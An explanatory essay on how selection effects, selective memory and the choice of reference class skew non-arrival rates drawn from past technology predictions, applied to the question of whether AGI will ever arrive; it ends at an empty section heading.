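# Selection effects in lists of predicted technologies, and what they do to estimates that AGI will never arrive

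## What a non-arrival rate is and how it is calculated

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. Most AGI forecasts concern when it will arrive, but a complete forecast also includes the probability that it never will. One way to estimate that probability is to look at earlier predictions. Many technologies that people confidently predicted never came, so AGI may never come either. A forecaster lists past predictions of new technologies, counts the technologies that failed to arrive, and uses their share of the list, called the non-arrival rate, as a starting estimate for AGI. The same history can yield a rate of 0% or 100%, depending on which predictions the forecaster includes and how strictly they are scored.

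Some academics still doubt, in late 2026, that AGI is close. *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues, 2026) calls the expectation baseless, arguing that nobody has a precise roadmap and that progress could stall at bottlenecks nobody has considered yet. This argument is about the field itself and doesn't rely on a count of past predictions. The economist John Quiggin does compare AI with an earlier predicted technology, but only in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026): "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

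### Two arguments from the same history

The historical argument is stronger if it leaves out novelists and uses only predictions by people who knew their subject, of which there are many. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) posted a request from Mark Palko for examples of high-profile goals that had proved far harder than people expected around 1970. Palko argued that the rapid progress of 1945 to 1970 misled researchers as well as futurists, and that they often promised results within a decade. Fusion reactors and the war on cancer head Palko's list. *5 Fantastic Technologies That We Still Don’t Have*, from the American engineering society ASME, lists technologies that seemed inevitable in the 1960s and 1970s: magnetically levitated (maglev) trains, holographic screens, flying cars, fusion power and orbiting cities.

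Engineers had a scheme for the orbiting cities and a target year of 1995. The cities never came, partly because spaceflight progressed slowly and partly because cheap solar power on the ground removed the economic reason for building them. So a technology can have serious engineers behind it, break no law of physics, and still never arrive because something cheaper does the job. Waiting does not always help, either. In *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, a review of Vaclav Smil's history of failed inventions, Rao recounts that the idea of travel through a near-vacuum tube is more than two centuries old, and that Smil lists its latest version, Elon Musk's Hyperloop, among the inventions that we keep waiting for.

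On this view, people who now expect AGI are in the same position as the fusion physicists of 1970, who were well informed and confident but had no working reactor to show. Unless someone can point to a difference that matters, the estimated chance that AGI never arrives should start near the non-arrival rate for technologies predicted by people in that position. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to find the flaw in the case for AGI, and the fusion physicists' contemporaries could not find the flaw in the case for fusion.

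History supports the opposite argument equally well. In the 1962 essay *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected technologies and discoveries that eminent people had declared impossible. The astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that humans could not fly. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that nobody could ever learn the chemistry of the heavenly bodies. Within half a century of his death, the spectroscope, which identifies substances by their light, had turned most of astronomy into astrophysics. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to reveal the structure of the atom, made fun of people who expected to harness its energy. The first nuclear chain reaction started in Chicago five years after his death in 1937.

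Clarke drew a law from such cases: a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he calls something possible, and very probably wrong when he calls it impossible. The reasoning behind the law is better than the law itself. Some technologies depend on a discovery that nobody can foresee, so not yet knowing how to build something is weak evidence that nobody ever will. Rutherford, for example, had no roadmap to a nuclear reactor. The same reasoning applies directly to the complaint by Hattiangadi and colleagues about the missing roadmap to AGI.

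Neither argument contains a rate, because ASME chose its five technologies for not having arrived and Clarke chose his for having arrived. Taken at face value, ASME's list implies that predicted technologies never arrive, and Clarke's implies that they always do. AGI would fit on either list, since some experts have promised it and others have dismissed it.

### From a list to a rate

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to inform a forecast about it. The base rate is how often some outcome occurs in that class. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff gives the usual reasons for starting a forecast with the base rate. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts based on comparable cases tend to be more realistic than forecasts based on the details of the new case, if the forecaster is equally skilled at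 both. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

When the class consists of predicted technologies and the outcome is failure to arrive, the base rate is a non-arrival rate:

non-arrival rate = cases that had not arrived when someone checked ÷ all cases in the reference class

Permanent non-arrival means that a technology never arrives, however long anyone waits, and no one can observe it directly. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century. A dozen years after his death, his biographer wrote that the machine "doubtless will forever remain, a theoretical possibility", but electronic computers working on its principles appeared in the 1940s. For a fixed list and a fixed standard of arrival, late arrivals can only lower the non-arrival rate, so the rate is an upper limit on the share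 of listed technologies that will never arrive.

A missed deadline is a third case. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, a website, includes the 1958 forecast by the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The technology arrived late, in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, so counting this entry as a non-arrival would be a mistake.

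The numerator and denominator both depend on choices. ASME's list gives 5 ÷ 5, or 100%. It includes maglev because maglev never beat aircraft or fast conventional trains, but the same article notes that seven maglev lines are in operation. If a running line counts as an arrival, the numerator drops to 4 and the rate to 80%. The denominator grows if the list also includes the predictions of Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar whom Clarke quotes. Bacon foresaw fast ships that one man could steer, chariots without animals, flying machines, and machines for walking on the seabed, and all four came true. Adding them to the engineers' five gives a rate of 56% if maglev counts as a failure and 44% if it does not. Bacon's four alone give 0%. None of these rates involves a factual error, but nobody should use any of them.

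A compiler meets the choices in this order:

1. Which predictions enter the list depends on the sampling frame, meaning the source of the predictions and the rule for taking them from it. Ask friends which gadgets from old films never came, and they will mention jetpacks and leave out video calls.
2. Someone then has to settle what each prediction was about, because the name of a technology can change its meaning between the prediction and the scoring. A family with a robot vacuum cleaner may or may not own the household robot that a magazine promised their grandparents.
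3. The compiler needs an arrival criterion, the stated condition under which a technology counts as having arrived. For the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who scores his own forecasts in public, the flying car arrives when any US resident with enough money can buy one, whereas ASME has in mind a flying car for every household.
4. The result also depends on the follow-up time, the years between a prediction and the date on which someone checks its outcome. A parcel due on Monday looks lost on Monday night and turns up on Wednesday.

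AGI raises the same questions as the technologies on the list. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser reports that the term's meaning has shifted since it appeared only in technical papers. A forecaster may therefore score old predictions carefully and then compare them with a target whose definition has changed.

The order of these choices matters because the first determines which predictions are on the list, and the later ones apply only to those. Careful scoring therefore cannot correct for predictions that were left out.

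### Selection on the outcome

Selection on the outcome occurs when a case's outcome affects its chance of entering the data. Investment funds are the standard example. An investor who wants to know how often fund managers do badly might look up every fund now on sale, but some of the worst funds have closed and are no longer listed. S&P Global's *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* reports that, of the US domestic equity funds in the bottom quarter for performance over one five-year period, 23% merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of those in the top quarter. If each group started with 100 funds, 77 bad ones and 90 good ones would remain. An investor who saw only these survivors would conclude that 46% of the funds in the two groups were bad, when the true figure was 50%.

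That is a small error, and it would not grow merely because more funds closed. Wealth Professional's *Active managers struggle again as SPIVA Canada data shows benchmarks still winning* puts the share of Canadian equity funds that merged or closed over the past decade at 47.1%. If good and bad funds had disappeared at the same pace, the remaining half would still show the right proportions. What does the damage is the difference between the two rates of disappearance, and the same holds for predictions. In terms of odds (non-arrivals divided by arrivals):

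odds of non-arrival on the list = true odds × (chance that a non-arrival gets onto the list ÷ chance that an arrival does)

If 20% of all predicted technologies fail to arrive, the odds of failure are 1 to 4. If failures are four times as likely as successes to be listed, the odds on the list become 1 to 1, and the compiler reports a non-arrival rate of 50%. If successes are four times as likely to be listed, the odds become 1 to 16, and the compiler reports about 6%. This bias does not depend on the size of the list, so a thousand predictions gathered this way are no more reliable than fifty, though they inspire more confidence.

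In the extreme case, a list excludes every prediction that came true, and its non-arrival rate is 100% whatever the true rate. The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* has 34 entries, of which 14 are still open. The other 20 are all wrong, as the title requires. The archive shows that distinguished people have misjudged AI, and what they got wrong, but readers can't tell from it how often they did so because it leaves out forecasts that came true. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) also mixes non-arrivals with other errors. It includes Thomas Edison's 1911 promise that turning iron into gold would be easy and the *New York Times*'s 1920 statement that no rocket would ever leave the atmosphere. Both were wrong, but only Edison's counts as a non-arrival, because rockets did later leave the atmosphere.

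Once the missing cases are back on a list, someone has to decide how to score them. S&P's SPIVA scorecard, which compares managed funds with market indices, counts a fund that closed as one that failed to beat the market, and finds that 92% of active US equity funds fell short over 20 years. Financial Planning's *Investment scorecard 'systematically' understates active performance, study says* describes a rival calculation that uses closed funds' results up to the date of closure, gives larger funds more weight, and compares them with index funds that investors could have bought. The resulting figure is 55%. Because the calculation makes all three changes at once, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the closed funds. The study was also supported by a group with an interest in the result, the Investment Adviser Association's Active Managers Council, according to the association's *Active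 Management Performs Much Better Than SPIVA U.S. Scorecard States* (2026). Still, anyone compiling a list of predicted technologies has to make the same decision about every project that its backers abandoned halfway.

### Why no single reference class is the correct one

Even if a compiler avoids all this and nobody picked the list by outcome, its members still have to resemble AGI, and they can do so in many respects. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of a hiker who meets a bear. The hiker could class the bear with land mammals, most of which are not dangerous, or with carnivorous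 predators, most of which are.

Hájek argues that every main interpretation of probability has its own version of the reference class problem. Many philosophers think it affects only frequentists, who define probability as a frequency within some class and so must name the class. But on Hájek's account it also affects subjectivists, who define probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by calling a 20% chance of permanent non-arrival a personal judgement, because something has to guide that judgement and a different class would have led to a different one.

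For new technologies, the choice of reference class can determine the result. *Meta question here*, another LessWrong discussion, grew out of a claim that past failures count heavily against both superhuman AI and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later. Cryonics belongs to a class with no known successes if it is grouped with promises of eternal life, such as religions and elixirs, but to one with several if it is grouped with techniques for recovering people from what doctors once considered irreversible death, such as heart transplants and resuscitation. One participant proposed a class for AI made up of shocking things that science was never supposed to do, such as flying machines and the transmutation of elements. This class is essentially Clarke's list and has the same selection effect.

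Every new technology has some feature that no earlier one had, and a class that requires this feature has a success rate of zero by definition. A participant in the same discussion pointed out that nobody had ever mass-produced 16-nanometre processors, which chipmakers have since done. Because such narrow classes give a rate of zero for every invention before it exists, they cannot be used to distinguish technologies that will arrive from those that won't.

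Reference classes work because cases that look alike on the surface often share the hidden causes of their outcomes. A class is more useful the more its cases share those causes, so the causes are a better guide to what belongs in it. Perpetual motion machines have never arrived, but physicists reject them because of what they know about energy, and the record adds almost nothing to that. Including them in a class for AGI raises the non-arrival rate without adding any information about AGI. Orbiting cities failed partly because no one would pay for them, which makes them a poor match for a technology that companies are racing to build. Fusion is a closer match, since decades of money and effort have not yet produced a commercial plant.

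Such reasoning rules out some reference classes but still leaves several defensible ones. On the different question of whether AGI will cause human extinction by 2070, Freitas-Groff found that reasonable ways of combining and interpreting reference classes gave anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics call this "reference-class tennis", because each side picks the class that suits it and the disagreement remains unresolved. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of results is informative, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low figure. This reply is fair, provided that the compiler publishes the whole spread. Forecasters who have applied the method to AGI timelines, including Tom Davidson in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, have used classes such as "ambitious STEM technology"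 and "notable mathematical conjectures", as Issawiki's *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* words them.

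## How memory and fame distort the list of predictions

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster has to fill it with cases, and most people do this from memory. They think of flying cars, or of an eminent scientist who said that something could never be done. They are judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. With predictions, the main problem is selective recall, where a prediction's outcome tends to affect whether anyone remembers or records it.

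### Four kinds of prediction

Vivid failures are the easiest to remember. In 1951 the magazine *Popular Mechanics* promised its readers a two-seat helicopter "small enough to land on your lawn". In *It's tough to make predictions, especially about the future*, Turchin recalls growing up in the 1960s convinced that flying personal transport would come very soon. It still hasn't, and people can easily notice its absence when they are stuck in traffic.

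People forget dull predictions that failed, and don't notice when lists leave them out. In *Technological predictions*, Wang reviewed a collection of the same magazine's forecasts and found that chemists in 1940 were trying to make grass digestible so that people could sprinkle it on bread for the vitamins. In 1926, scientists talked of making food from coal.

Successful predictions are almost as easy to forget once the technology has become ordinary. Wang's examples include frozen meals, which the magazine predicted in 1947, and Turchin's include a 1937 item about cooking a ham sandwich with radio waves. Turchin remarks that this item must have looked ridiculous at the time, while the personal helicopter sounded quite reasonable. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as having been predictable all along, makes a microwave oven seem so obvious now that foreseeing one hardly counts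 as a prediction.

People remember that a predicted technology arrived if an expert had dismissed it. Rutherford's 1933 remark that atomic energy was "moonshine" is famous, but the predictions of atomic energy are much less so. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) documents four decades of them. The chemist Frederick Soddy was convinced that people would one day harness the atom. In 1922 the physicist F. W. Aston said that the release and control of atomic energy might be humanity's greatest achievement, and the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky called it inevitable, though perhaps a century off. Robert Millikan, Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were skeptical. Bohr said in 1936 that the goal seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Atomic energy therefore belongs on a list of predicted technologies that arrived, but it is listed mostly because people remember the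 experts who dismissed it.

An invented example shows how the four kinds have opposing effects. Suppose people have predicted 1,000 technologies, 300 of which never arrived, and remember 60% of the striking cases and 2% of the rest.

| Kind of prediction | Made | Remembered | Effect on the non-arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid failure (flying car) | 50 | 30 | Over-represented, so the rate rises |
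| Dull failure (powdered grass) | 250 | 5 | Under-represented, so the rate falls |
| Success that experts had dismissed (atomic energy) | 50 | 30 | Over-represented, so the rate falls |
| Success that became ordinary (frozen meals) | 650 | 13 | Under-represented, so the rate rises |

The remembered list has 78 entries, 35 of them failures, which gives a failure rate of 45% instead of the true 30%. The bias arises because one failure in 6 is striking, compared with one success in 14, even though striking failures and striking successes are equally memorable here. The wording of the question can distort the rate far more. Asking only for promises that failed gives a rate of 100%, as in ASME's list, and asking only for mistaken dismissals gives 0%, as in Clarke's.

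### The size of the error

The rule for odds given earlier can be turned into a formula for the rate itself. Let q be the true non-arrival rate, and suppose that failures are k times as likely to be remembered as successes. If people remember a success with probability r, they remember a failure with probability kr. The remembered failures then make up krq of all predictions, the remembered successes make up r(1 − q), and r cancels:

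observed rate = kq ÷ (kq + 1 − q)

Because r cancels, only the ratio k matters, as with the closed investment funds. With a true rate of 30% and k = 3, the observed rate is 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or 56%. With k = 1/3, it is 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 12.5%. In the table's example, k is about 1.9.

Anyone who knows k can work backwards from the observed rate, p, to the true one:

q = p ÷ (p + k(1 − p))

An observed rate of 56.25% with k = 3 gives back the original 30%. But an observed rate of 50% implies a true rate of 25% if k is 3, 75% if k is 1/3, and 9% if k is 10. So a forecaster who knows only that k is between 1/3 and 3 learns very little from a list on which half the technologies failed.

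k is rarely known. Measuring it would require a complete record of the predictions from some source, good and bad, and then finding out which of them people remember. A forecaster with that record could calculate the non-arrival rate directly and would not need the correction. A value of k measured on one list also cannot safely be applied to another, because it depends on who is remembering, what question prompted them and when. Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future*, a survey of old forecasts, mentions electric cars and videophones among the promises that had been coming "Real Soon Now" for decades. Both have since arrived, so two predictions that people remembered as vivid failures are now ordinary successes that they forget.

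### Lists selected for failure

Writing predictions down does not remove the bias if the writer collects only failures. *Eighty-two named predictions. Most of them aged badly* (Cuth, 2026) gathers dated technology forecasts made between 1940 and 2026, including promises of self-driving cars by 2020 and a burst of enthusiasm for 3D television in 2010 and 2011. Most did not come true, and a handful came true years late. Cuth concludes that capable people consistently underestimate how long a hard technology takes. That may well be right, but the collection cannot establish it, because Cuth looked for predictions that had not come true by their due dates. Cuth acknowledges this, writing that successful predictions exist but "don't make a compelling archive".

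Cuth also describes a filter that operates before anyone knows how a prediction turned out. Experts who name a confident date get headlines, speaking invitations and investment, while those who say they don't know when something will work get none of these. This filter is separate from k, because even a compiler who recorded every published forecast would be sampling the more confident forecasters. If confident forecasts miss more often than cautious ones, the share of misses in print will overstate how often forecasters as a whole miss.

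The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, a collection of AI forecasts on the website Boys Who Cried AI, has the problem described earlier, that every settled entry is a failure. No finite value of k can correct such a list, because the formula turns an observed 100% back into 100%. The list also counts roughly one technology many times. At least a dozen of its 20 settled entries are about human-level or superhuman AI, including Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast that machines would do any human work within twenty years and Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence within three to eight years. Treating these missed deadlines as a dozen failed technologies would count AGI's absence a dozen times as evidence that it will never arrive. Fame makes this mistake easy, because well-known people are repeatedly asked about the same thing. Simon, Minsky and Eliezer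 Yudkowsky each appear twice, and Elon Musk appears three times.

Forecasters who were right seem to attract less attention. Rule Forty-Two graded nine futurists, and the highest score, 75%, went to David Goodman Croly, a New York newspaper editor who published 53 concrete predictions in 1888. Forty were correct, including air travel and the triumph of electricity over steam. Rule Forty-Two calls him "the greatest prophet you've never heard of". Many of his correct predictions were political, so his score does not measure how often predicted technologies arrive.

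The *Popular Mechanics* forecasts show how a title can make predictions seem less accurate than they were. The magazine's editors and the science-fiction author Gregory Benford collected them in a book called *The Wonderful Future That Never Was*, and Turchin found the material online as *The Future That Never Was*. Turchin points out that the name suggests most or all of the predictions failed, when some failed spectacularly, some succeeded just as spectacularly and many fell in between. *Looking back into the future*, a page from Benford's university, UC Irvine, sums up the hundreds of predictions made between 1903 and 1969 as "Most didn't happen". Wang, who read the book, thought that most of the predictions made before 1950 had come true and most of the later ones had not, except in communications.

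These verdicts differ partly because nobody was looking at the full set of predictions. According to the publisher's description on Goodreads' *The Wonderful Future That Never Was*, the book contains "the very best" predictions from hundreds of articles, so the editors had already chosen for entertainment. SFScope's *Popular Mechanics looks at 65 years of predictions* (2011) reports that the magazine then put fifty of them online as a sample of its "brilliant—and dubious" forecasts. Turchin retold four, three of which never came true. He included the personal helicopter because he was writing about flying cars, and a house that the housewife of 2000 would clean with a hose because he found it the funniest. At each step somebody picked the predictions that made the best reading, so a reader who sees only the last four cannot tell what share of the magazine's forecasts came true.

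### Lists selected for surprise

The book that contains Clarke's essay on failed prophecy also has his table sorting inventions into the expected and the unexpected. His account of the unexpected ones begins with X-rays. Clarke wrote that nobody had imagined seeing inside the human body before Wilhelm Röntgen discovered them in 1895. The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* notes that Clarke does not seem to have based the table on any data, such as a search for the earliest mention of each idea. He asked whether the device would baffle a brilliant mind of the past, as a television set, but not a helicopter, would have baffled Leonardo da Vinci.

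The unexpected column can contain only things that exist, since nobody can name an invention that is both unforeseen and still missing. Its non-arrival rate is therefore zero by construction. The expected column is more useful because it includes failures. Rule Forty-Two lists its entries, which range from automobiles, telephones and robots to levitation, teleportation and communication with the dead. There are 17 if observing the past and observing the future count as one. Eight have arrived, comprising seven kinds of machine and the transmutation of elements, which Rutherford achieved in 1919. The non-arrival rate is then 53%, or 41% if death rays and artificial life also count as arrived. But the entries are old human daydreams that Clarke happened to think of, so the column is a poor match for technologies that informed people expected.

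Atomic energy is hard to classify as either expected or unexpected. Clarke wrote that no scientist could have predicted the bomb or the reactor, because uranium fission came as a complete surprise. Fission did surprise physicists, and Badash and colleagues found no earlier speculation about splitting heavy elements. But Soddy, Aston and others had predicted usable energy from atoms, though not the mechanism. A compiler who files atomic energy under "unexpected" removes a successful prediction from the list and so raises the non-arrival rate.

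### Four famous cases and an objection

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, both use famous surprises to argue that experts can't be trusted when they call a technology impossible or remote. Both cite the same three cases. Rutherford dismissed atomic energy shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and ran the first one three years later. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and he and his brother flew two years later. Yudkowsky adds a fourth case, the general surprise at nuclear weapons when the Hiroshima headlines appeared.

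Michael Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting*, agrees with much of the conclusion but doubts that these cases support it as well as they seem to. Some of the reasons are in Ord's own footnotes. Rutherford's confident dismissal of atomic energy irritated Szilard into looking for a way to release it, so his prediction helped to make itself wrong. (Benford credits an H. G. Wells novel for Szilard's idea.) When asked what he meant by "remote", Fermi said ten percent. If he was well calibrated, one in ten of the things he gave that probability should have happened, and this may have been one of them. Checking his calibration would require his other forecasts, including the forgettable ones.

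Aird's more important objection is that four cases make a small, non-random sample. Ord and Yudkowsky either went looking for failures or already knew of some, a habit that the forecasting researcher Luke Muehlhauser has noticed on both sides of the debate about long-range forecasting. Aird argues that such evidence would look much the same whether experts were right 99% of the time or 1% of the time. Suppose experts have dismissed 1,000 technologies. If they were right 99% of the time, ten dismissals were wrong, and if they were right 1% of the time, 990 were. Someone looking for four wrong dismissals could find them either way. Four dismissals drawn at random would be far more informative. All four would be wrong in about 96% of draws if experts were right 1% of the time, but in fewer than one draw in 100 million if they were right 99% of the time.

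One reader of Aird's post objected that the Szilard story supports Ord and Yudkowsky, because a technology must be very hard to predict if an offhand dismissal can set off its discovery. Another pointed out that whatever probability Fermi meant by "remote possibility", the people who heard the phrase got the wrong impression, and that one of the best-informed physicists of the time still thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. Both points are sound, but they concern how hard technologies are to foresee, and Aird was asking how often experts get them wrong.

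A third reply, which addresses the sampling problem directly, is that hand-picked cases can be informative if they come from a small set. If history contains only about 100 important inventions, and aeroplanes and nuclear weapons are two of them, then at least 2% of important inventions took almost everyone by surprise, however selectively someone chose the examples. Aird accepted that this matters, since AGI would be an important invention. The argument gives a valid lower limit if both inventions really were surprises. But a lower limit of 2% is compatible with experts being nearly always right. All 100 inventions also arrived, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many predicted technologies never do.

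### Whether the famous quotations are genuine

Some well-known wrong predictions are less wrong than they look, and a few were made up. Rutherford did use the word "moonshine" about atomic power, but reports of his speech differ. Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011) reproduces two of them. In *The Times*, he said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine, and in *Nature* he warned that such hopes were "the merest moonshine". The version in Badash and colleagues limits the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". With that qualifier, Rutherford was right. He was talking about the new particle accelerator in his laboratory, which used far more energy than it released because only about one proton in 100 million hit its target.

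Rutherford was also less dismissive elsewhere. Around 1930 he told a senior British defence official that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence, and in 1936 he said in a public lecture that slow neutrons opened new possibilities. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford played down atomic energy on purpose because he feared a weapon. Ord replies that in that case the public still could not trust what a leading authority said. That is true, but Rutherford's dismissal would no longer be an example of an expert misjudging a technology.

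The only evidence for Wright's fifty-year prediction is a speech he gave in France in 1908, seven years after he supposedly made it. Aird suggests that he may have made the story up, embellished it over time, or once said something in frustration that he didn't mean as a forecast. Though Aird doesn't make this argument, hindsight bias is an unlikely explanation because it tends to make people remember having been right, and Wright remembered having been badly wrong. A wish to tell a good story would explain his account better, as would his having actually made the prediction.

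Aird also spot-checked a list, cited by Yudkowsky, of eminent people declaring flight impossible. He looked up two of the quotations. The first appeared to be substantiated, but he found the other only on inspirational pages that gave no source. An untraced quotation may still be real. The best-known false one is "Everything that can be invented has been invented", which many collections attribute to Charles Duell, the head of the US Patent Office in 1899. Duell in fact expected the twentieth century to bring far more invention than the nineteenth. A made-up dismissal of a technology that later arrived distorts estimates as much as a well-remembered genuine one, because it brings one more success to mind and lowers the remembered non-arrival rate.

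### Famous predictions about AI

The same question about fame came up over *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), which examined five predictions: the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI research, John Searle's Chinese Room argument, Ray Kurzweil's forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that AI systems would tend to have. The three researchers tried to judge each by what people knew at the time, because hindsight bias leads people to misremember even their own forecasts as correct.

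Judged by expertise and method, the Dartmouth proposal should have been the most reliable prediction. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the designer of an early IBM computer helped write it, and it broke the problem into sensible parts. It predicted that ten people working for a summer could make a significant advance on one or more of those parts, such as getting machines to use language, which proved far too optimistic. Dreyfus had no background in computing and insulted those who did, yet he correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade. Armstrong and colleagues concluded more generally that experts are overconfident.

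An online commenter objected that the choice of cases had made this conclusion almost inevitable. A group of experts who made very cautious claims in the 1960s would probably never have become famous, so a study of famous predictions will contain too many bold ones. According to the reply, the objection was fair, but overconfidence is close to universal and also appears where fame plays no part, as in polls taken at conferences.

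Armstrong and colleagues also had some broader evidence, from a search of the online literature that had found 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. Those dates looked little better than random guesses. Leaving out dates after 2100, the experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27, and over a third of all the forecasts put AI between 15 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters didn't have to be famous to be included, but they did have to publish something that a search could find, so Cuth's point about confident forecasters still applies. The collection supports the reply on dates. But a technology that misses its predicted date may still arrive later, so even a fair sample of dates would not show how often predicted technologies never arrive.

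## Drawing a list without looking at how the predictions turned out

A compiler can avoid most of these filters by deciding what goes on the list before looking at what happened. This requires a source with clear limits that was finished before anyone knew the outcomes, such as every 1955 issue of one magazine or the proceedings of one conference. A category like "famous forecasts of the twentieth century" has no clear limits, so the compiler stops searching whenever the list feels long enough.

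The compiler takes every prediction of a new technology in this source or, if there are too many, a random sample of them. The sample can be fairly small. If the true non-arrival rate is 30%, about 95% of random samples of 100 predictions will have a rate between 21% and 39%. That range is wide, but it narrows as the sample grows, unlike the bias in a remembered list.

The compiler should write down the exclusion rules before scoring any predictions, because it is tempting to relax a rule that would remove an interesting case. Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes a study he commissioned for Open Philanthropy, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. The researchers publicly registered their plan in advance but then used a slightly different set of documents, a change that Muehlhauser disclosed. The study took forecasts from reports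 by organisations such as the United Nations, NASA and the think tank RAND. To be included, a forecast needed a clear time frame of at least ten years, a due date that had passed, an identifiable method and wording specific enough to check.

The list also needs a rule for duplicate predictions. Suppose a magazine made 20 predictions and ten failed, but eight of those ten were for the same lunar base, repeated in different issues. The non-arrival rate is 50% if we count predictions, but 23% (3 failures in 13) if we count technologies. The second rate is the relevant one because AGI is one technology. Mullins dropped one report, *Our Common Future*, because it cited other people's forecasts and made none of its own.

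Finally, the compiler keeps a log of every case that drops out, with the reason. Mullins's log starts with 769 forecasts. Of these, 761 were specific enough to assess, and the researchers managed to check 435. They then removed 12 outliers, which left 423 for the statistical analysis. A reader who saw only the final 423 could not tell that the rule against vague wording excluded eight forecasts, while lack of time and information excluded more than 300.

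### Whose predictions to use

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to coming true, even though the newest were 36 years old. The share of predicted technologies that had not arrived was probably lower than this suggests, because the collection included predictions about the effects of technology, which did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. It also included predictions that things would stay as they were, which a list of predicted technologies would leave out.

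Wise also found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the field, so restricting a list to people who knew their subject might hardly change the rate.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of forecasters that nobody could accuse him of choosing because they had been right. He was arguing that people should take long-range predictions about AI seriously, so he had a stake in the result. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), he explains that he vaguely remembered hearing of the "Big Three" of science fiction, searched the web for the phrase and chose the names that came up: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He had first looked briefly for their predictions and found a couple of articles with a few good and bad examples.

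Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research then gathered 475 files, covering about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. They extracted the predictions by pattern-matching and by hand, and scored them with the help of contractors. They left out the fiction, so the writers were judged on work that had not made them famous. Among predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, 171 were right, 218 were wrong, and 69 were ambiguous or near misses. Excluding the last group, 44% were right. Clarke supplied 71% of the entries, so the overall result mostly reflects his accuracy.

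Some wrong predictions were about technologies that did arrive later. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, which was wrong, but robots have explored Mars since. A prediction can also be right because a technology didn't arrive. Heinlein, for example, gets credit for predicting that there would be no time travel.

A compiler who uses Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists also doesn't choose the names, because other people drew up the list for other purposes. Some of these futurists made few predictions that can be scored. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt mostly wrote too vaguely, and most of what Jacque Fresco and Gerard O'Neill predicted lies too far in the future. On a strict reading, Patrick Dixon was right about 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil in 4 of 59 cases (7%), and Michio Kaku about 3% of the time in the first part of a 1997 book. These figures are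 far below those for Asimov and Clarke, but the grading was also harsher, so they do not show that professional futurists are worse than novelists. A compiler who notices how badly the list did and adds some better forecasters from memory for contrast is selecting on the outcome again.

Mullins's documents came from institutions, and Open Philanthropy chose them for analytical rigour and relevance to its work. Of the 435 forecasts that the researchers checked, 152, or 35%, came true on time. A forecast counted as on time if it was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast for 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Only 128 of the forecasts were about technology, and 47 of those succeeded. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's essay had guessed that think tanks would do somewhat worse than the Big Three, because their authors are trying to look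 respectable as well as to be right. The 35% is lower than the novelists' 44%, but Mullins counted a technology that came too early or too late as a failure, and most of the forecasts weren't about technology, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the guess was right.

### Classics and bold claims

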